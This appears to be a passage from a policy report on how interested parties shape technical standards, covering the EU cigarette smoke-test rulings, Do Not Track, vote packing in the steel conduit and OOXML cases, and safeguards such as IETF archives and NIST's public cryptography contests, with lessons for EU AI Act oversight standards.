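In the summer of 2018, a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking and 14 other organisations asked the Dutch product safety authority to enforce the limits on filter cigarettes. They argued that cigarettes exceed the limits when people actually smoke them. The authority refused, and the foundation took the case to a Rotterdam court, which referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

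In February 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-160/20 that the method was valid and binding on manufacturers, according to its press release, *Filter cigarettes* (2022). The method did not bind the general public, including health campaigners, because the EU had never published the ISO standards in its Official Journal. The Rotterdam court then ruled that the method was inconsistent with the directive because it took too little account of the part of the filter that smokers block.

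The Dutch government and the tobacco industry were on the same side in the appeal. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 21 April 2026* (2026) lists the safety authority and the health ministry's state secretary as applicants alongside Philip Morris, British American Tobacco and other manufacturers. The appeal court asked the Court of Justice whether the foundation could still reject the ISO method if it had been able to read the standards.

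According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the new case, C-155/24, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), people must have free access to standards that a directive like this one refers to, and the EU must bear the cost. But everyone in the case had already had access to the official text, so the foundation couldn't use any other method to get cigarettes withdrawn from the market.

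So the campaigners won the right to read the test without paying, but they cannot use a better test to challenge cigarettes. TabakNee's Dutch commentary, *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?*, criticises this outcome. The French National Committee Against Smoking's *Cigarette emissions* (2026) notes that the European Commission can adapt the method to new science. That is now the most direct way to change it, but it depends on the Commission's willingness to act.

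CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and stressed that it does not affect copyright in standards. The judgment strengthens the argument that people should be able to read cited AI standards free of charge, although those standards, unlike the smoke test, are voluntary.

### What counts as "tracking"

Advertising companies with code on a web page can recognise a visitor's browser, usually by a unique number in a small file called a cookie. Companies with code on thousands of sites can use this to record what the visitor reads and buys. Do Not Track was a signal, written "DNT: 1", that a browser sent with each request to say that the user objected to being tracked. The signal didn't block anything, and each company that received it decided how to respond, so its effect depended on the agreed meaning of "tracking".

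American consumer groups proposed a Do Not Track list in 2007, modelled on the list of people telemarketers may not call. The FTC supported the idea in 2010, and browser makers began to add a Do Not Track signal. In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, formed a working group to define the signal. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that about 40 people from advertisers, browser makers, publishers and public interest groups came to the first meeting that September.

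The W3C group working on Do Not Track never fully settled its fifth agenda item, *What is the definition of tracking?* (2011). Some members thought tracking included a shop recording what customers do on its own site, while others thought it meant following people from one company's site to another's. The question attracted more than 200 emails over three and a half years.

More money was at stake in the disagreement over what advertising networks had to stop doing. Privacy groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wanted the rule to be "do not collect". EFF argued that governments can demand stored data and companies can change their policies, so the only reliable protection is for the data not to exist. Mozilla, the FTC and European regulators also supported limits on collection. Advertisers preferred "do not target", under which they would stop choosing advertisements based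 on a person's browsing history but keep collecting data. They said they needed the data to detect fraud, prove that advertisements had run and satisfy auditors.

A compromise looked possible for a while. In June 2012, EFF, Mozilla and Stanford researchers proposed letting companies aim advertisements at groups of at least 1,024 people without identifying anyone in them. Advertisers were open to targeting groups but refused to give up the unique numbers in their cookies.

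### How the advertisers' definition shrank

In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), which ran the American industry's own opt-out scheme, promised to honour the Do Not Track browser signal within nine months. At the time it expected few people to use the signal. By April 2013 fewer than 2 million Americans, under 1% of the population, had adopted the industry's scheme.

Then Microsoft announced in May 2012 that its next browser would send the signal by default. The working group agreed in June that browsers should not do this, because the signal was meant to express a user's choice. But any browser, antivirus program or router could add it with a few lines of code. By July 2013 a lawyer for the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, reported that 20–25% of users were sending the signal and predicted the share would reach 50%. He said treating it as an opt-out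 was "no longer tenable".

The DAA's new proposal kept the Do Not Track signal but changed the definition of tracking. W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision on “What Base Text to Use”* (2013), by the group's two chairs, compares the proposal with the group's June draft. In the June draft, tracking meant keeping or using any data that could be associated with a particular user or device after the page loaded. In the DAA's text, it meant keeping or using the web addresses that a particular user visited on unrelated sites. Both allowed exceptions for purposes such as security.

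The difference determined whether the Do Not Track signal would have any effect users could notice. Suppose a woman with the signal switched on visits two florists' websites that both carry code from the same advertising network.

| What the network wants to do | June draft | DAA proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the addresses of the pages she visited, to target advertisements | Not allowed | Not allowed |
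| Delete the addresses but keep a score for "likely to buy flowers" under her cookie number | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Show her flower advertisements because of that score | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Show her one florist's advertisements because she visited that florist | Not allowed | Apparently allowed |
| Keep some data to detect fraud | Allowed, with limits | Allowed, with limits |

Under the Digital Advertising Alliance's definition, a company could truthfully say that it did not track a user while still profiling them. The proposal therefore did not even amount to "do not target", which the advertisers had previously offered. Industry was also divided, with Apple objecting that the definition was too loose and an association of online publishers objecting that users would not expect targeted advertisements after turning on Do Not Track.

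### Votes, departures and closure

In July 2013, the chairs rejected the DAA's text as the basis for further work. One of them, the law professor Peter Swire, left in August to join a government review, and the DAA left in September. Privacy advocates and advertising groups rarely agreed, but both voted to disband in a poll of the remaining members, according to Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that took part. The new chairs continued the work despite the vote.

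For *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, Tene and Hughes (2014) interviewed participants about why the group had made so little progress. By March 2014 the group had held 105 conference calls, typically 90 minutes long. Its rules required consensus, but members did not know whose agreement counted. At an early workshop, participants hummed to show which definition of tracking they preferred. Advertising associations joined alongside their own member companies, which one privacy researcher saw as a way to block agreement more than to win votes.

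Delay suited companies that could keep tracking in the meantime, as the campaigner Alexander Hanff argued. Tene and Hughes reasonably object that industry was not a single bloc. Some companies worried less about the privacy groups than about competitors using the standard against them.

That worry had some basis. In December 2013 the chairs chose the definition that had met the "least strong objections", as co-chair Brookman (2013) told the group. It covered data about a person's activity across different companies' sites, so a company remained free to record what people did on its own sites. A commentator in AdExchanger, an advertising trade publication, complained that this restrained small advertising firms and left Google, Facebook and Amazon largely alone. The complaint is self-interested but partly right, because a company with a search engine, a video service and a social network learns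 a great deal from its own sites.

The public record still doesn't show that the largest companies wrote the definition for their own benefit. The June draft, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Brookman, West and colleagues, 2013), had two editors at the time, one from a privacy group and one from Google. A definition can favour dominant companies even when their opponents support it, and privacy advocates had long accepted different rules for the site a user chooses to visit.

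W3C closed the group in January 2019 because, according to its closure notice, "adoption has not proceeded" (Jia, 2019). Most websites had ignored the signal. Yahoo, whose representative had written dozens of emails in support of the DAA's text, stopped honouring the signal in 2014. A California law had required sites since that year to disclose how they responded to it, but a site could comply by stating that it did nothing.

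### The opt-out signal that has a law behind it

Global Privacy Control, the successor to Do Not Track, is technically almost the same. A browser sends a short signal with each request, and the website's operator has to decide how to respond. But California's privacy law gives residents a right to stop businesses from selling their personal data or sharing it for advertising across different companies' sites. In July 2021 the state made clear that businesses must treat the signal as a use of that right, according to *Do Not Track*, a wiki page from IDESG, a group working on online identity.

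A year later the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which California's attorney general accused it of, among other things, ignoring the signal. Another state law, signed in October 2025, requires browsers to offer such a signal from January 2027. Microsoft's default had helped to destroy Do Not Track because advertisers were free to abandon it once too many people used it, but they are legally required to honor this signal.

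The IDESG wiki attributes the failure of Do Not Track to commercial interests that dominate W3C, but this explanation omits the lack of a law requiring companies to comply. Advertisers had little reason to accept a strict definition when they could ignore the standard without penalty, and privacy groups had little reason to accept a weak one. California ended the argument by defining "sell" and "share" in law, though privacy groups did not get everything they had wanted. The new signal restricts what companies do with data more than what they collect, and a large platform can still record what people do on its own services.

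### Test conditions, legal force and AI oversight

Like "as intended" and "tracking", the open terms of Article 14, such as "effectively" and "safe state", let whoever defines them change the duty without changing the law. The cigarette case is especially awkward for people who want measurable results in the oversight standard, because the tobacco directive already has them. It sets limits in milligrams, and laboratories outside the industry's control check them, but the test conditions are weak.

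A test of human oversight could have the same weakness. Reviewers of job applications will do better in a test than at work if the test gives them few applications and obvious errors. If prEN 18229-3 requires a pass mark but lets the provider choose the workload and the errors, the provider can improve the result without improving oversight in use, much as cigarette makers used ventilation holes to get better test results. The standard would need to tie the test to real working conditions, and someone would have to revise it as products change.

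The AI standards have more legal force than Do Not Track had, but less than the cigarette smoke test. A provider can't ignore Article 14 as websites ignored Do Not Track, but it doesn't have to follow the harmonised standard, and following it brings only a presumption of conformity. An authority with evidence that reviewers miss most errors at work can therefore argue that a system breaches Article 14 even if the system passed the standard's test. The Dutch foundation had no such option, because the directive itself prescribed the smoke test. The AI Act thus leaves more room to correct a bad definition, provided that an authority has the evidence and is willing to use it.

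Getting that evidence is harder for AI. RIVM needed cigarettes from a shop and a machine with different settings. To test oversight of a hiring tool, an outsider needs the tool, people who use it the way its real users do, and a set of applications for which the right answers are known. The provider or employer may refuse access. Researchers can use simulated recommendations, as in the CV-screening experiment above, but this shows how people behave in general, not whether a particular product meets the law. Interruptibility is easier to test, since anyone with access can press stop and count the steps the system takes afterwards. The quality of a log is also fairly easy to check, but only for someone who is allowed to read it.

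The two older cases also differ in how soon outsiders could see who had proposed what. Readers of the Do Not Track mailing list could see the DAA's definition, ask what it allowed and object within days. The tobacco industry's part in the ISO method became widely known only after courts had opened the companies' files, when the method had already been in use for years. JTC 21's working groups are now much closer to the tobacco case, so the first people to notice a flaw in one of their definitions may be those who tried to rely on it.

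## Fights over procedure: steel conduit and Office Open XML

A company can also win a standards fight by changing who votes. American steel companies did this in 1980 to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code. In 2007, Microsoft and its rivals recruited voters when ISO and IEC considered Office Open XML, a file format for office documents.

### The vote on plastic conduit

Conduit is the tubing that carries electrical wires through a building's walls and floors. In 1980 almost all conduit sold in the United States was steel. A company called Indian Head had begun to sell conduit made of PVC, a plastic, which it described as more flexible, cheaper to install and less prone to short circuits. To sell it widely, the company needed approval in the National Electrical Code. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, revises the code every three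 years.

Governments had given the Code much of its force. According to the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court hearing in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), 26 states had adopted the Code word for word and 19 with amendments. Testing laboratories normally refused to list products that didn't meet the Code, and many insurers refused to cover buildings that didn't.

One of the association's expert panels first rejected the plastic conduit and then approved it, subject to a vote at the annual meeting on 20 May 1980. A simple majority of the members present would decide, and anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote.

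The U.S. Supreme Court's judgment in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) describes how Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to fill the meeting with new members. They recruited 230 people and paid over $100,000 for their membership, registration and attendance. Allied alone recruited 155, including employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. At the meeting, group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits where to sit and how to vote. None of the recruits spoke against the proposal, but it lost by 394 votes to 390, and without their votes it would have passed by 390 to 164.

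Indian Head appealed to the association's board. The board refused the appeal because the steel companies had circumvented the rules but not violated them.

The steel companies did have a safety argument, since scientific evidence indicated that burning PVC might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. The association later cautiously allowed plastic conduit, first in buildings of less than three storeys in 1984 and then in all buildings in 1987. The recruits may therefore have voted for the safer outcome, but few of them had the technical documents they needed to judge.

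### Why the Supreme Court allowed the lawsuit

In 1981 Indian Head sued under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. The jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted partly because it believed plastic was unsafe, but that it had still "subverted" the process and unreasonably restrained trade. The jury awarded $3.8 million for lost profits, which the law triples to $11.4 million.

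The trial judge overturned the verdict under *Noerr*, a 1961 case in which railroads had run a deceptive publicity campaign to get laws passed against truckers. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't cover attempts to influence government. Allied argued that it had the same protection, because so many governments copied the Code that packing the meeting was a way to influence legislation. Its lawyer admitted that this wasn't "a very elegant process" but compared it to democracy.

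An appeals court sided with Indian Head, and in June 1988 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed by seven votes to two. Courts presume that a government acts in the public interest, but they can't presume this of a private association in which some voters would profit from shutting out a competitor. No government had given the association official authority, and it wasn't a legislature just because governments routinely copied its Code. The Court also ruled that obeying the association's rules was no defence, because an association can't make anticompetitive conduct lawful by adopting rules that fail to prevent it.

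The ruling covers only a financially interested company that "exercises decisionmaking authority" in a standards body made up of market participants, not one that merely tries to persuade others. The damages were for the harm that exclusion from the Code caused by itself, not for sales lost because governments had made the Code law. The Court decided only that Allied had no immunity, and left open exactly when conduct like Allied's breaks antitrust law.

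The two dissenting judges objected that people who help write safety codes would now risk being sued. Calkins (1988), in *Developments in Antitrust and the First Amendment*, agreed that the decision created new uncertainties, but thought it might also help resolve inconsistencies in earlier case law.

### Microsoft's format on the fast track

A file format determines how a program stores a document, and therefore which other programs can open it. In 2006 ISO published a standard for the OpenDocument Format (ODF), which the free program OpenOffice used. Some governments wanted to buy software that used standard formats, so Microsoft had a strong commercial reason to get ISO's approval for its own format, Office Open XML (OOXML), which Word uses for ".docx" files.

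Microsoft first took Office Open XML to Ecma International, an industry standards association, with about 2,000 pages of documentation. Two Microsoft employees chaired the Ecma committee, whose members included Apple, Intel and the British Library. A year later the documentation had grown to about 6,000 pages. Ecma approved it in December 2006, with IBM casting the only vote against.

Ecma could submit its standards directly to JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology and the parent of today's SC 42. On this fast track, national standards bodies receive a finished text and have 30 days to report conflicts with existing standards, then five months to vote. An expert would have had to read about 40 pages a day, including weekends, to finish OOXML in five months.

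Microsoft argued that people had billions of documents in its older formats and needed a standard that could preserve them accurately. It also saw room for more than one document standard. Its opponents replied that ODF already did the job in under 900 pages, and that a text modelled on Microsoft's software would favour that software. They had commercial motives too. IBM and Sun Microsystems supported ODF, and Microsoft accused IBM of leading a global campaign to stop ISO and IEC from even considering its format.

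### Eleven new voting countries

To be approved, the format needed at least two-thirds of the votes from JTC 1's "participating" countries, and no more than a quarter of the votes from all countries could be against it. Abstentions didn't count.

While the format was on the fast track, the number of participating countries rose from 30 to 41, according to Computerworld's *Critics*. *Microsoft Fails to Gain Approval for OOXML* (Updegrove, 2007) reports that nine of the 11 newcomers voted yes, one no, and one abstained. The other 30 countries cast eight yes votes and 14 no votes, with eight abstentions. Excluding abstentions, the newcomers raised the share in favour from 36% to 53%, well short of two-thirds.

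Updegrove suspected that Microsoft had urged the newcomers to upgrade, but acknowledged that he could only infer this from their votes. His law firm represented OASIS, the consortium that developed ODF, so he was not neutral. In *P Country Upgrades Continue* (Updegrove, 2007), he also found that the document formats subcommittee had grown from 23 members to 48 in about eight months.

| Test | First ballot, September 2007 | Second ballot, March 2008 |
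|---|---|---|
| Participating countries in favour (at least 66.7%) | 17 of 32 votes, or 53% | 24 of 32 votes, or 75% |
| All countries against (at most 25%) | 18 of 69 votes, or 26% | 14% |

### The annulled vote in Sweden

Each country decided its vote through its own standards body. In Sweden, a working group had discussed the format for six months, and most of its members were expected to reject it. Then more than 20 companies, many with strong links to Microsoft, joined in the days before the vote on 27 August 2007. According to The Local's *Microsoft accused of buying Swedish votes* (2007), a small company could join for 17,000 kronor, a little over $2,000. The group approved the format by 25 votes to six, with three abstentions (The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* (2007)).

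A Microsoft employee had emailed two partner companies, asking them to join and mentioning marketing help and extra support. Microsoft's own account, *Open XML*, calls the email a breach of company policy and says the employee withdrew it within hours. It also says that IBM had called many of the same partners to ask them to vote no, and that Google had joined late as well. A spokeswoman for the Swedish standards body confirmed that both sides had joined very late and that its rules allowed this.

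On 30 August, the Swedish body annulled the vote because it had evidence that one participant had voted more than once. It had no time to hold another vote before the international deadline, so it decided to abstain (The Register's *SIS nixes OOXML approval* (2007)). If everyone had voted only once, the result would apparently have stood, even with the late joiners' votes. The Swedish body later changed its rules so that members must take part in the work before they can vote.

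### The resolution meeting and the second ballot

The failed ballot produced about 3,500 comments. After removing duplicates, the organisers had 1,027 issues for a five-day meeting in Geneva in February 2008. At eight hours a day, that left two minutes and 20 seconds for each. South Africa later complained that the delegates had discussed only 67 of Ecma's 1,027 proposed answers. They dealt with the rest by voting on a form, a method they had approved by 29 votes to none, with two abstentions.

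Countries then had 30 days to change their votes. They could read the changes agreed in Geneva, but not a complete revised text. BetaNews' *ISO certifies MS Office Open XML, just barely, with 75% approval* (2008) reports that ten participating countries, including the United Kingdom and Norway, changed their votes to yes. Seven of the ten had voted no the first time. ISO (2008) attributed the approval to the revisions. That is plausible for at least some countries, because many had attached specific technical objections to their first vote.

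In Norway, most of the technical committee wanted to keep the country's no vote, but the national standards body's administrators changed it to yes. Members of the committee protested to ISO.

The newcomers mattered less in the second ballot than critics often suggest. Eight of the 24 countries in favour were newcomers. Without them, 16 of the remaining 24 votes would have been in favour, which is exactly two-thirds and still enough to pass. Microsoft's format passed because established members changed their minds.

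### Four appeals against the result

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. South Africa objected to the way the Geneva meeting had approved most of the changes. It was also concerned that "large multi-national organizations" could influence many national bodies, which led to block voting.

The heads of ISO and IEC advised their management boards not to take the appeals further. In their memo, reproduced in Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals* (2008), they called the complaint about the missing final text "correct but irrelevant", since the countries were voting on the original text and the agreed changes. They answered the complaint that countries had too much to read in too little time by saying that each country had been free to judge this for itself when it voted. They also noted that Brazil, which wasn't a participating member, technically had no right to appeal.

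In August 2008, the ISO and IEC boards let Office Open XML go ahead because none of the appeals had the support of two-thirds of their members (press release in Updegrove, *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals*, 2008). Six countries then publicly questioned ISO's relevance (Mail & Guardian, *SA joins ISO dissent over Microsoft decision*, 2008).

The heads of ISO and IEC reasoned much as the fire protection association's board had in 1980. They checked whether anyone had broken the rules, and left it to the voting countries to judge whether large companies had dominated the process. That is a reasonable way to decide an appeal, but it gives no protection when the rules themselves are weak.

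### What became of the format

The published standard has a "strict" version, which omits many features left over from Microsoft's older software, and a "transitional" version, which keeps them. Microsoft Office could later save documents in the strict version but used the transitional one by default. Joinup's *complex singularity vs openess* (2014), from the European Commission's website on public-sector software, reports that many of the standard's features were still tied to versions of Microsoft's software. It quotes Michael Meeks, a developer of the rival program LibreOffice: "Nobody is using only OOXML Strict".

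National bodies had therefore obtained a cleaner format that few people used. Microsoft's argument was partly right, though, because LibreOffice and Google Docs can open .docx files, and a public specification makes such programs easier to write. ODF also remains a standard, and some governments still require it.

If an AI standard offered both a strict and a lenient way to gain the presumption of conformity, most providers would probably choose the lenient one too.

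### Which of these tactics could work in JTC 21

| Tactic | Earlier example | Under JTC 21's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit individuals to vote on the standard | Steel conduit | Blocked, because only countries vote |
| Bring in new voting countries | OOXML | Very difficult, because the 34 member countries already have a vote |
| Fill a national committee shortly before a vote | Sweden | Possible if that country's rules allow it |
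| Change a country's vote against its committee's wishes | Norway | Depends on that country's rules |
| Submit a finished text from elsewhere | OOXML | Possible through ISO and IEC, but the Commission can refuse to cite it |
| Approve a text with most comments undiscussed | OOXML | Possible under the October 2025 shortcut |

National voting makes it much harder to pack a meeting, because a company that sent 230 employees to a JTC 21 plenary would gain no votes. Small countries such as Malta are also less useful as allies than they were in JTC 1, because their votes carry less weight. Since 2023, EU law has allowed only representatives of national standards bodies to make the main decisions on standards requested by the Commission. This rule mainly affects ETSI, where companies can vote directly.

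National committees are the weak point. Multinationals already sit on several of them, and the Swedish case shows how cheaply a company's partners can join one. A company that wanted to defeat a strict clause on stopping AI systems would do best to win over the committees of a few large countries. How easily it could do so depends on 34 different sets of rules.

In one respect, JTC 21's current procedure is worse than the fast track that critics attacked in 2008. Countries that approved OOXML with comments could change their vote after seeing how their comments were handled. The October 2025 shortcut removes that second vote. A country that supports most of the draft on human oversight but wants a stricter stop clause in the first edition must therefore vote no and hope that enough others do too.

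### Could a competitor sue in Europe?

European competition law could also apply to a packed vote. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and anyone harmed can seek damages in a national court. Indian Head's damages were tripled, but a European claimant would receive only compensation for its loss.

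Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard normally doesn't restrict competition if participation is open, the procedure is transparent, companies remain free to ignore the standard, and anyone can use it on fair terms. The guidelines also call for objective and non-discriminatory rules on who gets a vote. The steel companies could have used some of this to their advantage, since the association they packed was open to everyone. However, meeting these conditions wouldn't excuse a separate agreement between competitors to shut out a rival.

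In the closest European parallel to the conduit case, the Swedish company EMC Development complained that large cement producers had used a CEN standard to exclude its type of cement. The Commission rejected the complaint, and in 2010 the EU's General Court upheld that decision, accepting the Commission's view that the procedure had been open and the standard wasn't binding. In early 2008 the Commission also asked national standards bodies how they had prepared their votes on OOXML, but it never issued a decision against Microsoft over those votes.

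Companies that agree with each other to do no more than the minimum can sometimes break competition law. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the agreement. AI developers could face a similar case if they secretly agreed to offer no better stop function than the standard required.

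A single company that coordinates its staff in seven national delegations is harder to challenge. Article 101 and the part of the Sherman Act that Indian Head used both require an agreement between separate companies. Indian Head could meet that requirement because Allied had conspired with other steel companies. Article 102 can apply to one company, but the Commission or a claimant would have to prove that the company dominates a market and abused that position. The company could also argue that any harm came from the Commission's decision to cite the standard, not from the company's conduct.

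Another difficulty is who could bring a claim. A start-up could point to lost sales, as Indian Head did, if large developers got its method of oversight excluded from the standard. A job applicant rejected by a poorly supervised hiring tool would struggle to show that a loss of competition harmed her, especially if every supplier found the weak standard equally convenient.

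## Safeguards that other standards systems have tried

Competition lawsuits come too late to prevent a weak standard, and they do little for people who aren't competitors. Standards bodies and regulators have tried other safeguards, some of which apply while experts are drafting the standard and others after the text is finished. Each targets a different fault, and the evidence that they changed outcomes is much stronger for some than for others.

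### Limits on one interest's share of the votes

In the steel conduit and Swedish votes, one side packed the meeting with its supporters. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits other organisations to write American standards, tries to prevent this with rules on balance. It expects voting committees to include different interests, such as producers and users. Under its usual criteria, no interest category has more than a third of the members of a committee on safety standards, or a majority on any other committee (ANSI, 2025). On a safety committee of 30, producers could have at most ten votes and would need six more from other categories for a majority.

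The limit is less strict than it sounds. ANSI describes these as the criteria used "historically", and nobody has to test for dominance unless someone with a direct and material interest complains in writing. Under procedures it clarified in June 2025, ULSE, which writes safety standards for electrical goods and many other products, requires only that no interest exceed 50% and "strives" for 33% (ULSE, 2025). *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) notes that balance has no generally accepted definition and that practice varies, sometimes dramatically.

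It is hard to find a clause that a balance limit demonstrably changed. Such a limit applies only to votes, so it couldn't have prevented a 1971 case in which there was no vote. McDonnell & Miller, which dominated the American market for a boiler safety device, had a new rival. It also had a vice-president who was vice-chair of the responsible subcommittee at the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He and the subcommittee's chair helped draft a letter asking the society about the rival's type of device. The chair then wrote the society's answer, which McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used to persuade customers that the rival's product was unsafe. The society later had to pay antitrust damages.

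The effect of a limit also depends on who counts as one interest. On Corporate Europe Observatory's list of 143 people in JTC 21, 78 came from companies or consultancies. If they count as a single interest and nobody else leaves, a one-third limit would allow only 32 of them to stay. If AI developers, companies that buy AI and consultants count as separate interests, all 78 could probably stay. Since JTC 21's working groups decide by consensus, a limit on membership would also do little to reduce the influence of a company that writes the first draft.

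Europe lets some of the weaker interests comment on draft standards but not vote on them. Since 2017, three of the EU-funded stakeholder organisations, ANEC, ETUC and ECOS, have been able to submit a formal opinion on a draft. If the opinion is unfavourable, the committee must consider the reasons and reply. The European Commission's *Implementation of the Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 from 2016 to 2020* (2022) reports that 76% of these opinions were favourable. The Commission notes that the others may lead to revisions, but does not say how many did.

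### Open archives at the IETF and W3C

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, addresses hidden authorship by publishing every version of a draft with its authors' names and usually their employers. Anyone can also join a working group's mailing list for free and read its archive. The group's chairs judge whether it has reached "rough consensus" instead of holding a formal vote.

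Such an archive records, for example, a dispute over TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Earlier versions had a mode that let anyone with a server's long-term key decrypt recorded traffic, and the working group planned to remove it. In September 2016 an employee of BITS, the technology arm of an American banking association, wrote to the public list and asked the group to keep the mode, because banks used it to inspect traffic on their own networks for fraud and faults. Participants refused. Supporters then proposed optional additions with a similar effect, but the group didn't adopt them, and the IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018 without the old mode.

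Anyone can therefore look up who asked for the change, why, and what the group answered. Nobody outside JTC 21 has such a record for the AI drafts. Openness probably helped the objectors, since people with no connection to banking could see the request and argue against it. But we can't tell from the archive whether a closed group of the same engineers would have decided differently.

The losing side could also turn to another standards body. Later in 2018 ETSI, one of the three standards bodies the EU recognises, published a variant of the protocol that lets a company decrypt its own recorded traffic. The IETF could only object to the name, "eTLS", which ETSI then changed.

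W3C also keeps public archives and names its members, but objectors there lost a dispute over copy protection. Encrypted Media Extensions is a standard that lets browsers play protected video. Its first page showed that its editors worked for Google, Microsoft and Netflix. EFF, the digital rights group from the Do Not Track dispute, wanted W3C's members to promise not to sue security researchers who examined the protection. W3C's leadership went ahead without such a promise, and EFF forced a vote of the members. The public archive had kept the objectors well informed, but they lost the vote in September 2017, when 108 members supported publication, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. EFF resigned the same day.

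Named affiliations can also be incomplete. IETF participants formally speak for themselves and state their own affiliation, so a consultant can name her one-person firm without naming the client who pays her. The W3C study mentioned earlier also found that an open list doesn't make participation broad.

### A random-number generator with a possible back door

Encryption software makes its keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages. In June 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard with four methods of generating random numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency.

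The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a number gives another point on the curve. This is easy to do, but working out the number from the two points is practically impossible. The generator holds a secret number s. At each step it computes:

new secret: s′ = x(s·P)

output: x(s′·Q), without its first 16 bits

Here x(…) means the horizontal coordinate of a point. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = d·Q. She sees one output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits to recover the point s′·Q. Then she multiplies it by d:

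d·(s′·Q) = s′·(d·Q) = s′·P

The horizontal coordinate of s′·P is the generator's next secret, so she can compute every later output. She can find which of the 65,536 guesses was right by checking them against a little more output.

The standard gave values for P and Q without explaining where they came from. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented this attack at a cryptography conference. They didn't accuse anyone of knowing d, and no test of the generator could show whether anyone did. Other researchers had already found that the generator's output was slightly biased. NIST nevertheless kept it in the standard. The security company RSA had made the generator the default in one of its toolkits in 2004, before NIST published the standard, and kept it as the default after the warning.

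In September 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden linked the NSA to a deliberate weakness in the standard. NIST advised against using the method within days. It removed the method from its draft revision in April 2014, almost seven years after the warning, and published the final revision in 2015.

The other safeguards, national voting and a balance of interests, also failed to stop Dual_EC_DRBG. ISO and IEC included it in an international standard in 2005, so the national standards bodies had voted for it. An ANSI-accredited committee for the financial industry adopted it too. Balancing interests helps little if most members rely on the same expert, as they did here on the NSA.

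The IETF's archive contains a 2008 proposal, which never became a standard, to make encrypted connections reveal more random data. One of its two authors was an NSA employee, and the draft gives her affiliation. Researchers later found that the extra data would have made an attack on Dual_EC_DRBG much faster. The archive made it possible to identify who wrote the proposal without a leak, but seeing the name alone had not alerted anyone to the problem.

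### NIST's review and its public contests

NIST asked a panel of outside experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, to review its process. In July 2014 they recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and document its decisions openly. They said NIST could still take the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess and reject it. In 2016 NIST adopted a new description of its process, which included transparency and openness among its principles.

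NIST already had a better method for its most important standards. In 1997 it invited the public to propose a new encryption standard, AES. It accepted 15 candidates and encouraged everyone to attack them. Deutsche Telekom entered a cipher called Magenta, and other cryptographers found a flaw in it at the conference where its designers presented it. IBM's entry reached the final five, but in October 2000 NIST chose a cipher by two Belgian researchers, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. A company's reputation or size was little help, because anyone could publish an attack and everyone else could check it.

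Later contests give more evidence that public analysis changes results. In 2016 NIST began looking for encryption that could withstand quantum computers. In February 2022 a researcher showed that he could break Rainbow, a finalist, in a weekend on a laptop. That summer, an attack that took about an hour on a single processor core broke SIKE, another candidate, whose designers included Microsoft and Amazon researchers. NIST standardised neither. In 2013 NIST had also planned to weaken some security settings of Keccak, the winner of another contest, to make it faster. Cryptographers objected in public, and NIST dropped the plan within months.

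These contests are slow. The one for quantum-resistant encryption took nearly eight years from the call for proposals to the first standards, and SIKE had been under scrutiny for almost five years before researchers broke it. They also don't remove every doubt about influence. In 2022 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein sued NIST for records of its dealings with the NSA during that contest.

### Formal objections to European standards

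In the EU, a finished standard can still be challenged. Under Article 11 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), a member state or the Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard if it considers that the standard doesn't entirely satisfy the legal requirements it aims to cover. Companies, consumer groups and individuals can't do this themselves. The objector must give detailed reasons.

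The Commission consults the committee responsible for the law in question, or other experts, and then decides whether and how to cite the standard, though it can't rewrite it. If it has not yet cited the standard, it can cite it, refuse, or cite it with a restriction. If it has, it can maintain, restrict or withdraw the citation.

Under older rules, the European Commission could also raise an objection itself. Its *OJEU citation EC checklist* now tells officials to find faults before citation rather than rely on later objections, which are more for the member states and Parliament.

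Objections are rare. The European Commission's *Notification system* page lists 43 notices from June 2013 to December 2025, about three or four a year. Ten date from one day in December 2015 and cover building products such as wood flooring. Most of the others concern ordinary goods such as lawnmowers, lifejackets and condoms. EN 71-1, the toy standard with the choking cylinder, appears twice.

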